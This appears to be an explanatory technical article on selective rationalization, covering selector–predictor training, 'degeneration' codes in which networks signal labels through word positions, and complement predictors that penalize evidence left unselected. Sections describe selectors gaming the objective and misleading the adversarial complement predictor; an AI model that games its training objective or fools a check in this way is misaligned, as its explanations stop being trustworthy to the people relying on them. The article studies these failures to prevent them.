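# Adversarial complement predictors and game-theoretic selective rationalization

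## What is selective rationalization, and how can two cooperating models cheat?

Selective rationalization is a way of building text classifiers that explain their own labels. One neural network, the selector, reads a text and keeps a few of its words. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and labels the text, for example as a "positive" or "negative" review. The kept words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation for the label. Developers train the two networks together on labelled texts, without marking which words matter.

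Selective rationalization is attractive because the predictor receives only the rationale as input. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) contrasts this with tools such as LIME and SHAP, which people apply to a finished model and which may highlight features that played no real part in its prediction. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this advantage a "certification of exclusion", meaning that a word outside the rationale cannot have contributed to the prediction.

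That guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the selector processes all the words, and its choice of which to keep can carry information about the ones the predictor never receives. Since the two networks are rewarded jointly, they can develop a code in which the selected words signal the label without being reasons for it. They can also produce a rationale that contains genuine evidence but leaves much of it out. One remedy trains a third network, the complement predictor, to predict the label from the unselected words, and penalizes the selector when the complement predictor succeeds.

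### The two-player method

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the method and tested it on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users describe a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste and rate each from zero to five stars. A short positive review of one beer's appearance, which Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use as an example, shows how the pieces fit together. (The "head" is the foam on top of the beer, and "lacing" is the foam that clings to the glass.) Suppose the selector keeps five of the words:

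| Object | Content |
|---|---|
| Full text, X | dark-brown/black color with a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing |
| Mask, Z | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Rationale, R | · · · · huge tan head · · · · thick lacing |
| Complement, R^c | dark-brown/black color with a · · · that gradually collapses, leaving · · |

The mask Z has one digit per word (the table ignores the comma), with a one for each word that the selector keeps. The rationale R is the text with the remaining words blanked out, and the complement R^c is the text with the rationale blanked out. Because the blanks stay in place, R shows both the kept words and their positions in the review.

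Training goes as follows. For each word the selector outputs a probability of keeping it, and the program draws a mask at random from those probabilities. The predictor estimates the rating from R. The program then computes a cost:

cost = (estimated rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped words)

The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first penalty favours short rationales, and the second favours whole phrases over scattered words. The mask in the table keeps five words and has three switches.

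The predictor's error changes smoothly with its parameters, so it can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the selector can't because it either includes a word or leaves it out. Lei and colleagues instead train the selector with a trial-and-error technique from reinforcement learning, sampling a few masks for each text and shifting the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. The selector learns what makes a good rationale only from this loss, which is the predictor's error plus two penalties on shape and has no term for what the words mean.

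Later versions keep the same design but change its components. Dai and Goebel replace the squared error with a loss suited to classification, penalize selections whose length differs from a target, and use an approximation that lets gradients pass through the selection step. Researchers call the arrangement a cooperative game because both networks do well when the prediction is accurate. The games in this literature take place between models during training. They are distinct from Shapley-value attributions, which use a different part of game theory to divide a model's output among its input features.

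The method did well in its first test, which used 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When Lei and colleagues trained for appearance, 96.3% of the words that their better selector kept were in sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A baseline that chose words by attention weights (the weights with which a network combines its inputs) scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%, respectively. But the test is lenient, because it counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even if it has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the beer.

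### Entropy and the three conditions

To say what the rationale should contain and the complement should lack, one needs a measure of how much a piece of text reveals about a label. The usual one is entropy, the uncertainty about the label Y in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

H(Y) is 1 bit if half of all reviews are positive and 0 if all of them are. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once R is known.

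Suppose that half of a balanced set of reviews mention thick lacing, and that 8 in 10 of those are positive, compared with 2 in 10 of the others. The uncertainty about a review's label is the same whether or not it mentions thick lacing, so the conditional entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. Knowing whether a review mentions thick lacing therefore removes about 0.28 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

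We cannot compute H(Y|R) directly for real text, but we can estimate it with a classifier's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. Over the whole population of texts, no classifier can push this average below H(Y|R), and an ideal one reaches it. This is why *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) can describe the two-player method as a search for the words with the greatest mutual information with the label, H(Y) − H(Y|R), even though the program only minimizes a prediction loss. The estimate is useful only if the classifier has learned patterns that hold beyond its training texts, which is not guaranteed with large networks.

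Yu and colleagues use these quantities to set three conditions on a rationale. The first is sufficiency:

p(Y|R) = p(Y|X)

The label probabilities given the rationale must match those given the full text. Taken alone this is easy to meet, since the full text is sufficient for itself. Hence a second condition, compactness, with limits s and c that the developer chooses:

Σ Zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

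The rationale may contain at most s words, and the mask may switch between zero and one at most c times, which limits the number of separate pieces. The two-player method already pursues both of these conditions. The comprehensiveness condition is the addition:

H(Y|R^c) ≥ H(Y|R) + h

The label must be more uncertain given the leftovers than given the rationale, by a margin of at least h bits. If the rationale settles the label completely (0 bits left) and the leftovers leave 0.72 bits, the condition holds for h = 0.5 and fails for h = 0.8. So it is a relative demand. It allows the complement to keep some information about the label, and how much depends on a number that somebody has to pick. With two equally common labels no choice above 1 bit is possible, because there is never more than 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with. (The comprehensiveness score, a later evaluation metric, is a different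 quantity despite the name.)

### Degeneration

Yu and colleagues introduced the comprehensiveness condition mainly to exclude a failure they call degeneration, in which the selector passes the label to the predictor through uninformative words or positions. In their toy example, each text is either positive or negative, and the full text always determines which. The selector predicts the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive.

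Under this scheme, the rationale for the positive beer review in the table is its last word, "lacing". Yu and colleagues also use a negative review that opens with "really cloudy" and closes with "no lacing". Its rationale is its first word, "really". Neither word explains anything, and both reviews end in "lacing". The predictor still gets every label right, because it only has to check whether the selected word came from the start or the end of the text.

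The scheme passes two of the three conditions. It is sufficient because the position of the kept word determines the label, so H(Y|R) is 0, as it is for the full text. It is also as compact as a rationale can be, with one word and one switch. But it fails comprehensiveness, because the words that express the opinion generally stay in the complement. The complement of the positive review, for example, still contains the description of the huge tan head and the word "thick". If such words still determine the label, H(Y|R^c) is also 0, and the condition requires 0 ≥ 0 + h, which is false for any positive margin h.

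"Cheating" is a figure of speech here, since no developer programs the code and neither network intends it. Training rewards whatever lowers the loss, and a code can lower it very well. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that, in joint training of this kind, the best available solution selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. The selector does the classification itself and encodes the answer in the position it selects. The length penalty, meant to keep explanations concise, favours this solution.

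The selector can still cheat when labels are noisy. A text of 13 words has 8,192 possible masks, and each can stand for a different degree of confidence, so the selector can transmit "probably positive" as easily as "positive". Jethani and colleagues showed that L2X, an earlier method that trains selector and predictor jointly, classified images of handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from one selected pixel. The brightness of a single pixel cannot distinguish ten digits nearly that accurately, so the information must have come from the pixel's location.

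But the theorem concerns the optimum, which training may not reach. Lei and colleagues obtained sensible phrases, which suggests that it often doesn't. Yu and colleagues think the type of task matters, because a numerical rating gives the selector finer feedback than a two-way label and so makes a code less likely to form. The models in the original experiments predicted ratings.

Yu and colleagues report what looks like a real case of this cheating with two-way labels. They trained the two-player method on short beer reviews that covered only appearance, counted scores above 0.5 as positive, and penalized rationales that had more than three pieces or used more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words. From one review it kept "dark-brown/black color" and left out the huge head and thick lacing. On the development set (reviews held back from training), the predictor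 reached 76.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for a classifier with the full text. Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so the selector can usually pick a colour word, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it learned to divide the colours into two groups, one for each label. Their full method, which adds a complement predictor and a selector that receives a predicted label, scored 80.4% and kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing" from the same review.

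Yu and colleagues call this "a clue of degeneration", and their caution seems right. Colour may carry some real information about how a drinker rates a beer's looks. From the negative review, the same selector kept "really cloudy lots" along with "yellow", and cloudiness is a fair reason for a low score. A poor selector under tight limits could also lose six points of accuracy without any code. Unlike the first-word/last-word scheme in the toy example, which would work perfectly on new texts, the colour scheme lost accuracy on them, so it also failed sufficiency. A developer could therefore have detected the problem with the colour words by comparing the two accuracies, but that check would have missed the toy code.

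More recent work suggests how such a code might start. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the selector's whole rationale for a positive beer review was a full stop. In an experiment on aroma reviews, they then removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it picked an arbitrary 10% of each text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments held little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns. Its accuracy did not carry over to the validation set, so this is overfitting and not yet a working code. But normal training would reward the selector for supplying more of the same patterns, which could turn them into a code.

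The 58% probably understates how much information the fragments contain, because the network was trained on whole reviews, not on texts missing nine-tenths of their words. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on random 10% selections from reviews labelled for appearance, and it scored 65.7%. The comparison is loose because the aspect and setup differ, but both figures are far below 95%.

### Genuine but incomplete rationales

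A rationale can also fail comprehensiveness when the selector and predictor share no code. Suppose the selector keeps only "thick lacing" from the example review, which is a real reason for a positive label. If that phrase is enough for an accurate prediction, adding "huge tan head" would lengthen the rationale without improving accuracy, so the length penalty discourages the selector from including it.

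*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) started from this problem in the detection of personal attacks in online comments. When a comment contains several insults, one may be enough to classify it, and a penalty on rationale length encourages what the paper calls "minimal sufficient masks". A moderator who sees only one of four insults gets a partial picture of the comment, and showing the same rationale to the commenter implies that the other three were acceptable. Carton and colleagues trained an adversary on the unselected text so that the rationale would include every attack. A year later, Yu and colleagues independently arrived at a similar design because they were concerned about codes.

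With both faults, the unselected text still predicts the label, so H(Y|R^c) is low. A low value therefore shows that something has gone wrong with the selection but does not identify the fault. The two faults can be distinguished by giving the rationale to someone outside the game. A person who reads "thick lacing" can tell that the reviewer was pleased, but neither a person nor a classifier trained without that selector could tell this from "lacing" or a lone full stop.

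A rationale can contain real evidence and still encode information it leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death among patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is relevant if a blood test shows an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, and perhaps a chest X-ray is relevant if the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two scans and then omit it from the rationale, because the predictor can infer whether the level was abnormal from which scan it receives. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls it "label leakage" when the selection encodes the label, as in the first-word/last-word scheme, and "feature leakage" when the selection encodes the values of omitted features, as with troponin.

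## How does a predictor trained on the unselected text change the training game?

The complement predictor that Yu and colleagues added makes the selector's loss depend on the unselected text, which it doesn't in the two-player method. A code then increases the selector's loss because it leaves the real evidence in the unselected text, where the complement predictor can learn to use it.

### The three players and their losses

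| Player | Input | Output | What lowers its loss | Relation to the selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Full text, X | Mask Z, which splits X into R and R^c | Good predictions from R, poor ones from R^c, and a compact rationale | n/a |
| Predictor | Rationale, R | Label probabilities | Good predictions from R | Cooperates |
| Complement predictor | Complement, R^c | Label probabilities | Good predictions from R^c | Opposes |

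The complement predictor trains as an ordinary classifier on texts with the selected words removed. Its loss has no term for the selector, and the two networks conflict only because the selector's loss falls when the complement predictor's rises. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of network for the predictor and the complement predictor, a bidirectional LSTM (which processes a text in both directions), so neither has a built-in advantage. After training, a developer can discard the complement predictor, because the selector produces the rationale and the predictor produces the label.

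Each predictor's loss is a cross-entropy in bits:

L_p = lowest achievable average of −log₂ p(Y|R)

L_c = lowest achievable average of −log₂ q(Y|R^c)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the predictor and the complement predictor assign to the correct label. With the best possible predictors, L_p equals H(Y|R) and L_c equals H(Y|R^c). During training, L_p and L_c are computed with the current networks, which may be far from the best. This gap causes most of the problems with the complement predictor.

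The selector minimizes a sum of four terms:

L_p + λ_gap × max(L_p − L_c + h, 0) + λ_len × max(Σ Zᵢ − s, 0) + λ_cont × max(Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁| − c, 0)

The second term turns the comprehensiveness condition into a penalty using a hinge, a function that stays at zero until its argument passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If L_p is 0.2 bits, L_c is 0.4 bits and h is 0.5, the hinge is 0.3. If the selector moves enough evidence into the rationale to raise L_c to 0.7, the hinge falls to zero, and raising L_c further doesn't reduce the penalty. Setting λ_gap to zero removes the complement predictor's influence and leaves essentially the two-player method.

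The last two terms limit the length of the selection and the number of switches. Lei and colleagues penalized every kept word, whereas this penalty applies only to words beyond the first s. This matters because Jethani and colleagues' theorem about one-feature codes assumes a penalty that grows with each selected feature. But exempting the first s words doesn't prevent bad selections on its own, since the two-player model that kept colour words in Yu and colleagues' experiment had the same kind of limits.

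L_p, the predictor's loss, appears twice in the objective. While the hinge is above zero, the predictor terms sum to (1 + λ_gap) × L_p − λ_gap × L_c, plus a constant, where L_c is the complement predictor's loss. With λ_gap = 1, a change that raises L_p by 1 bit lowers the selector's loss only if it raises L_c by more than 2 bits. With λ_gap = 10, L_c must rise by more than 1.1 bits. The required increase is always more than 1 bit, so a change that raises both losses equally cannot lower the selector's loss.

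These formulas correct the ones printed in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In the printed version, each predictor minimizes the negative of its cross-entropy, which would train it to be as wrong as possible. The symbol L_c denotes both the complement predictor's loss and the continuity penalty. The printed continuity penalty also applies the maximum at each word separately, so it is always zero when c is 1 or more. The intended meaning is still clear. The hinge step of the appendix's proof uses positive entropies, as does the selector's objective in *A Game-Theoretic and Introspective Framework for Interpreting Neural Predictions* (2019), an unfinished draft of the same paper.

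### A phrase against a code

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and contain "thick lacing" somewhere in the middle, while the other half are negative and contain "no lacing" there. No other word carries information about the label. The margin h is 0.5 bits, and every selection below is within the limits on length and switches.

| What the selector keeps | L_p | L_c | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
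| First word if negative, last word if positive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The lacing phrase | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An arbitrary uninformative word | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the first-word/last-word code, both losses are 0, so the hinge is 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. If the selector keeps the phrase instead, the complement predictor can only guess. A guess between two equally common labels costs 1 bit, and 0 − 1 + 0.5 is below zero, so the hinge is zero. (This assumes that the blanks themselves reveal nothing about the label.)

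The two-player loss cannot separate the first two rows, since L_p is 0 in both. Adding the complement predictor separates them for any positive λ_gap, as long as both selections are within the limits. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that a selection meeting all three of their conditions minimizes the objective.

A rationale that contains real evidence but omits some of it incurs the same penalty as the code. Suppose each positive review also contains "huge head" and each negative one "no head". A selector that keeps only the lacing phrase leaves the head phrase in the unselected text, so L_c is 0 and the hinge is again 0.5. The selector has to keep both phrases to bring the hinge to zero in every review.

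### One training step

The draft describes the updates as alternating. The two predictors learn while the selector stays fixed, and then the selector learns while the predictors stay fixed. With the losses replaced by accuracies, as explained below, one step looks like this:

```
for each labelled text (X, Y) in a batch:

    # 1. Sample a mask
    compute the selector's probability of keeping each word
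    draw each Z_i (1 = keep, 0 = drop) from those probabilities
    R   = X with the dropped words blanked out
    R^c = X with the kept words blanked out

    # 2. Update both predictors, with the selector fixed
    predictor:             gradient step to reduce -log2 p(Y | R)
    complement predictor:  gradient step to reduce -log2 q(Y | R^c)

    # 3. Update the selector, with both predictors fixed
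    a_p = 1 if the predictor's top label is Y, else 0
    a_c = 1 if the complement predictor's top label is Y, else 0
    reward = a_p
             - lambda_gap  * max(a_c - a_p + h, 0)
             - lambda_len  * max(number of kept words - s, 0)
             - lambda_cont * max(number of switches - c, 0)
    selector:  step along reward * gradient of log(probability of Z given X)
```

The last line is a policy gradient, the trial-and-error technique that Lei and colleagues also used. The selector assigns a probability π(Z|X) to every possible mask, and the aim is to raise the average reward, Σ π(Z|X) × reward(Z). The reward itself has no useful derivative, but the probabilities do. Since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, the gradient of the average reward is

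Σ π(Z|X) × reward(Z) × gradient of log π(Z|X)

This is again an average over masks, so the program can estimate it from a few sampled masks. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same form for training language models, with the model's output in place of the mask.

Suppose the selector chooses each word independently and currently keeps "thick" with probability 0.3. If it computes that probability from a score with a logistic function, the gradient of the mask's log-probability with respect to the score is 0.7 when the mask includes the word and −0.3 when it doesn't. If masks with "thick" earn an average reward of 1 and masks without it earn 0.5, the average update is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about +0.1, so "thick" becomes more likely.

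Single updates are much noisier than this average. Every word in a mask receives the same reward, so when "a" and "thick" appear together, "a" gets as much credit as "thick", and only repeated sampling can distinguish their effects. The draft lists an exploration rate of 0.05, which usually means the program chooses at random 5% of the time, so that it continues to try words it now rarely selects.

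Yu and colleagues replace the two cross-entropy losses with accuracies in the selector's reward "to have bounded rewards for training stability". Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A predictor that gives the correct label a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 20 bits on that text, enough to outweigh the rest of the batch. With accuracies, no single text can count for more than one error. The margin h is then a difference in accuracy instead of bits.

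The paper's description leaves open whether the program applies the hinge to each text or to the average over a batch. If it applies to each text, with λ_gap = 1, h = 0.5 and a mask within the limits, there are four possible rewards:

| Predictor | Complement predictor | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.5 |

In the lacing example, the code scores 0.5 on every review once both predictors have learned to use their inputs. The phrase scores 1 when the complement predictor guesses wrong and 0.5 when it guesses right, for an average of 0.75. The phrase therefore still scores higher, but by a smaller margin than it would under a perfect measure of uncertainty that lucky guesses didn't affect.

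### The warm start on AskUbuntu

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues found that training all three networks from scratch worked much worse than introducing them gradually. The task was to find existing questions relevant to a new one on AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. They framed this as classifying pairs of questions as relevant or not. The selector picked words from both questions, and one predictor judged the pair from those words while the other judged it from the rest.

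Training had three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full questions.
2. Freeze that classifier, use it as both predictor and complement predictor, and train only the selector.
3. Train all three networks together.

Their tentative explanation is that the program selects words differently in training and testing. During training, it samples words at random using the selector's probabilities, but during testing it keeps only words with a probability above 0.5. In the first few epochs (passes through the training data), almost every probability is below 0.5. If a question has 100 words and each has a probability of 0.2, the predictor trains on about 20 words per question, but the rationale at test time is empty. The score on the development set therefore doesn't change, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. By the time the selector produces a usable rationale, the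 predictor may already have overfitted.

This explanation would apply equally to the two-player method, but the warm start probably has two further benefits. In step 2 the complement predictor can already classify text, so the selector cannot lower its loss merely because that predictor is untrained. A code also cannot form in step 2, because the frozen predictor learned from full texts and cannot adapt to a private signal. Both protections weaken in step 3, when the predictors start learning again.

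Figures in the unfinished draft fit this account. They come from beer reviews, with a selector that receives a predicted label and keeps 20% of the words. Recall is the share of the words annotators marked that the selector also kept.

| | Accuracy, pre-training only | Recall, pre-training only | Accuracy, after joint training | Recall, after joint training | Recall, joint training without pre-training |
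|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 77.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 59.6% | 30.6% |
| Three players | 84.5% | 72.9% | 86.9% | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Without the complement predictor, joint training raised accuracy by ten points while recall fell by eleven, as one would expect if the networks were drifting towards a code. Both measures rose when the complement predictor was included. Pre-training made little difference to recall in the three-player game, which suggests that the complement predictor provided much of the same benefit on this task. These results are tentative because the draft gives one figure per cell, leaves other cells in the same table blank and doesn't describe the pre-training, which may have differed from the AskUbuntu procedure.

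The warm start also has a drawback. On AskUbuntu, the best development score often came after only a few epochs of step 3. Yu and colleagues suspect that stopping there left the selectors undertrained, which they give as one reason the unselected text still predicted relevance fairly well.

### A complement predictor that lags behind

The loss that the program measures for the complement predictor has two parts:

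measured loss = H(Y|R^c) + shortfall

The shortfall is the extra loss from using the current network instead of the best possible one. Formally, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the network's. The hinge rewards the selector equally for two ways of raising the measured loss. The selector can move evidence into the rationale, which raises H(Y|R^c), or leave the evidence in a form that the complement predictor cannot yet use, which raises only the shortfall.

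At the start of training from scratch, the complement predictor knows nothing and gives each label a probability of about one half. Its loss is 1 bit whatever it receives. In the lacing example, the hinge is then zero for the code as well as for the phrase, so for the moment the complement predictor provides no reason to prefer the phrase. If the selector and predictor settle on a code during this period, the penalty appears only later, as the complement predictor learns what "thick lacing" means, and the selector then has to abandon a scheme on which the predictor already relies. (A predictor that locks the selector into an early poor choice is a known problem in its own right, and it can occur without a complement predictor.)

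The complement predictor can also lag behind the selector later in training. Some reviews contain both a lacing phrase and a head phrase. If the complement predictor has learned only about lacing, the selector can keep the lacing phrase and leave the head phrase in the complement. The measured loss on these reviews is then 1 bit, even though the complement fully determines the label and H(Y|R^c) is 0. Once the complement predictor learns about heads, the selector can swap the two phrases, and the loss will be high again if the complement predictor can no longer predict from lacing phrases. The two networks could repeat this cycle for a long time without the selector ever keeping both phrases.

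Giving the complement predictor several updates for each update of the selector would make this harder, but it would take more computation. A developer can also check for it after training by freezing the selector and training a new classifier on the complements. If the new classifier does much better than the one from the game, the complements contained evidence that the game's predictor missed. Yu and colleagues trained a separate classifier this way for the two-player models, which have no complement predictor. For the three-player models, they report the accuracy of the complement predictor, apparently the one from the game, which could understate how much evidence the unselected text contains.

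### A complement predictor that is confidently wrong

The selector can sometimes raise the complement predictor's loss above what it would be with no evidence at all. Suppose the predictor has learned that "no" signals a negative review, because "no head" and "no lacing" are common complaints. A positive review contains "thick lacing" and "no flaws". The selector keeps "thick lacing" and leaves "no flaws" in the complement, so the predictor gives the positive label a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits. If the selector had removed all the evidence, the predictor could have given each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit.

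If a complement predictor is wrong every time on a task with two labels, the complement must contain the label, because swapping the predictions gives the right answer. Further training would teach the predictor to make the swap itself, so the selector's gain lasts only until the predictor catches up or the selector finds a new way to mislead it. When the two labels are equally common, an average loss above 1 bit is a useful warning sign that something is misleading the predictor, since any classifier can achieve 1 bit by always giving each label a probability of one half.

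The hinge limits how much the selector can gain this way. With a simpler objective, L_p − λ × L_c, the selector could lower its loss indefinitely by making the complement predictor more wrong, even if the rationale became useless. With the hinge, the gain stops growing when L_c reaches L_p + h, so it is at most λ_gap × (L_p + h). In the lacing example that maximum is half of λ_gap, and raising the complement predictor's loss from 1 bit to 6.6 bits on every review gains the selector nothing.

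But the hinge limits only the size of the gain, and a selector can still get all of it by misleading the complement predictor. Because L_c is an average, a few very bad predictions can satisfy the margin for the whole dataset. Suppose the predictor is perfect, and the complement predictor is confidently wrong on one review in 13, with a loss of 6.6 bits, and confidently right on the rest. The complement predictor's average loss is about 0.51 bits, just enough to satisfy a margin of 0.5. The hinge is then zero, even though the complement predictor predicts the label correctly for 12 reviews out of 13.

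Using accuracies blocks this route. Each wrong answer then counts once, however confident it is, so with a perfect predictor and a margin of 0.5, the selector avoids a penalty only if the complement predictor is wrong on at least half of the reviews. If the program applies the hinge to each text, however, the selector benefits from pushing the complement predictor's accuracy below chance, which requires leaving misleading evidence in the unselected text. A complement predictor that guesses is right half the time and gives the selector an average penalty of 0.25, whereas one that is always wrong gives it none. The published tests show no sign that selectors did this, since the complement predictors stayed well above 50% accuracy on beer reviews.

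Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a related cap. They penalize the correct class's probability given the complement only while it exceeds a fixed threshold, so their model doesn't have to reduce that probability to zero. In the three-player hinge, the threshold changes with the predictor's own loss.

### The margin and the weights

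With a larger margin, the selector must move more evidence into the rationale. If h = 0.5 in the lacing example and the hinge applies to average losses, the selector can keep the phrase in half of the reviews and use the first-word/last-word code in the other half. L_p is still 0 and L_c averages 0.5 bits, so the hinge is zero. Only a margin of 1 bit would force the selector to keep the phrase in every review.

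A margin can also be too large for the data. Suppose reviewers are so inconsistent that even the full text gives the right label with a probability of only 0.88. This is realistic, since a classifier with access to the full text scored 87.6% on one of Yu and colleagues' beer tasks. The uncertainty given the full text is then about 0.53 bits, and no rationale can do better. L_c cannot exceed 1 bit unless the complement predictor is misled, so the gap between the two losses is otherwise at most 0.47 bits, which is less than a margin of 0.5. The hinge then stays above zero, and training keeps rewarding the selector for misleading the complement predictor.

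The weight λ_gap trades off against the penalties on shape. Suppose a one-word code is within the length limit, keeping the decisive evidence takes two words more than the limit allows, and each extra word adds 0.3 to the loss. With λ_gap = 1 and h = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for the code and 0.6 for the evidence, so the selector does better with the code. Raising λ_gap to 2 reverses this, but it also doubles the reward for exploiting a weak complement predictor and makes the selector's updates depend more on a network that is still changing. A looser length limit would also favour the evidence, but if it were loose enough, the selector could keep the entire text, which would leave the complement empty and provide no explanation.

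Yu and colleagues chose their settings by predictive accuracy on the development set, without looking at annotated rationales, which a developer would normally lack. But accuracy can be equally high whether the selected words form a phrase or a code that works on new texts, so it is a poor guide to whether the margin is large enough.

### Reports of unstable training

Several later papers describe the three-player game as hard to train, but they offer limited direct evidence. According to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), earlier remedies for training problems, including control of the complement, "still require careful tuning" or reduce accuracy. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) offers the milder criticism that a third component makes training more complicated or more resource-intensive.

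Brinner and Zarrieß give a more specific mechanism for models trained by policy gradient. The training signal is weak, so a strong penalty on the shape of the rationale can overpower it, and the selector then keeps either no words or all of them. Keeping every word leaves the complement empty, which perfectly satisfies the complement predictor's part of the objective, so only the length penalty counts against it. The mechanism does not depend on a third player, and Brinner and Zarrieß list it among the faults of rationalized classifiers in general.

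The comparison in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* comes closest to a replication. The paper scored rationales by F1, which combines precision and recall against human annotations. Adding the complement predictor lowered the two-player method's score from 72.8 to 68.2 on beer appearance, changed it by less than a point on aroma and palate, and raised it from 24.1 to 28.0 on film reviews. These mixed results are consistent with a method that is sensitive to its settings, but they don't establish instability, which would require repeated runs with different random starting points. The paper reports the spread across runs only for its own method.

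An adversarial game with three players can be stable. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) studies a different game, in which the adversary selects features instead of classifying the unselected text. Its results varied little over ten runs in most settings, and the paper recommends keeping a good snapshot from the middle of training if the players don't converge. A snapshot would also help in the game with a complement predictor, provided that the developer evaluated it with a new classifier trained on the unselected text.

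Differences in training technique make later comparisons harder to interpret. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) trained the three-player models with policy gradient and the competing methods with a straight-through estimator, which applies a hard mask when making predictions but treats it as continuous when computing gradients. This estimator usually gives the selector a less noisy signal than policy gradient does. A poor score for the three-player game could therefore come from the policy gradient, the complement predictor or both.

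## Can the complement predictor read the label from the gaps?

In the lacing example, the complement predictor had to guess after the selector removed the lacing phrase. This assumes that the gaps reveal nothing about the label, which isn't always true. If the selector removes words more often from one class of text than from the other, the complement predictor can predict the label from the gaps alone. Carton and colleagues had this problem with their extractive adversarial network, which detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and changed the training procedure to address it.

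### The selector's cost

Carton and colleagues wanted a selector that keeps every attack in an abusive comment and little or nothing in a harmless one. The label y runs from 0 (no attack) to 1 (a clear attack), and the selector minimizes a cost with four terms:

cost = [f(R) − y]² + λ₁ × (number of kept words) + λ₁λ₂ × (number of switches) + λ₃ × [f₂(R^c) − f₂(all blank)]²

f is the predictor's estimate of y and f₂ is the complement predictor's. The first three terms come from Lei and colleagues. The fourth compares the complement predictor's output on the unselected text with its default, the output it gives when every word is hidden. If the unselected text contains no evidence, the two outputs should be about the same.

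With the settings that worked best (λ₁ = 0.0015, λ₂ = 2 and λ₃ = 1), keeping a three-word insult from the middle of a comment adds about 0.01 to the loss: 3 × 0.0015 for the words and 2 × 0.003 for the switches. If the selector instead leaves the insult in the complement, where it raises the complement predictor's output to 0.9, and the default is 0.05, the fourth term is (0.9 − 0.05)², or about 0.72. So the selector should keep the insult even if another one already gives the predictor enough evidence.

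A more obvious fourth term would reward the selector for the complement predictor's errors. For an abusive comment, this would make little difference, because the largest error comes from an output of 0, which is close to the default of 0.05. For a harmless comment, however, the largest error comes from an output of 1, so the selector would be rewarded for making the leftover text look like an attack, for instance by removing "not" from "you are not an idiot". Carton and colleagues' term doesn't contain the label and pulls the output towards 0.05 for both kinds of comment, which penalizes this trick.

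### Setting the default output

The default depends only on b, the bias in the predictor's output layer. When every word is hidden, the recurrent network contributes nothing, and the output is 1/(1 + e^−b). Random initialization leaves b near zero, which gives a default of about 0.5. Carton and colleagues set b to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, to get a default of 0.05.

This matters most for harmless comments. With a default of 0.5, an empty rationale has a squared error of 0.25, so the selector has to keep some words to bring the estimate down. With a default of 0.05, the error is only 0.0025 and the selector can keep nothing. The starting value of b had a lasting effect, even though training could in principle find a good value by itself. Starting b at −2.94 improved both the model's loss and its agreement with human annotators, whether Carton and colleagues then trained b or held it fixed.

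They point out that this setting doesn't suit beer reviews, which have no natural default. It can also conflict with the fourth term. A complement predictor that finds no evidence should predict the share of attacks among the texts it trains on. If half of them are attacks, that is 0.5, and the selector pays (0.5 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, even for text that reveals nothing. (This assumes that the complement predictor has the same default as the predictor. The paper describes the setting only for the predictor.)

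### Forerunners in image localization

Carton and colleagues acknowledge a similar idea in research on locating objects in images. Wei, Feng and colleagues noted in *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing* (2017) that a classifier may recognize a dog by its head alone, which is a poor guide to the dog's outline. They erase the region the classifier relies on most, fill it with the average pixel value of the training images, and retrain the classifier, which then has to use the body. They repeat this until retraining fails, then merge the erased regions. Their method doesn't train a selector to defeat the classifier, but *Find it if You Can* (2020) later trained a localizing network and an adversary against each other.

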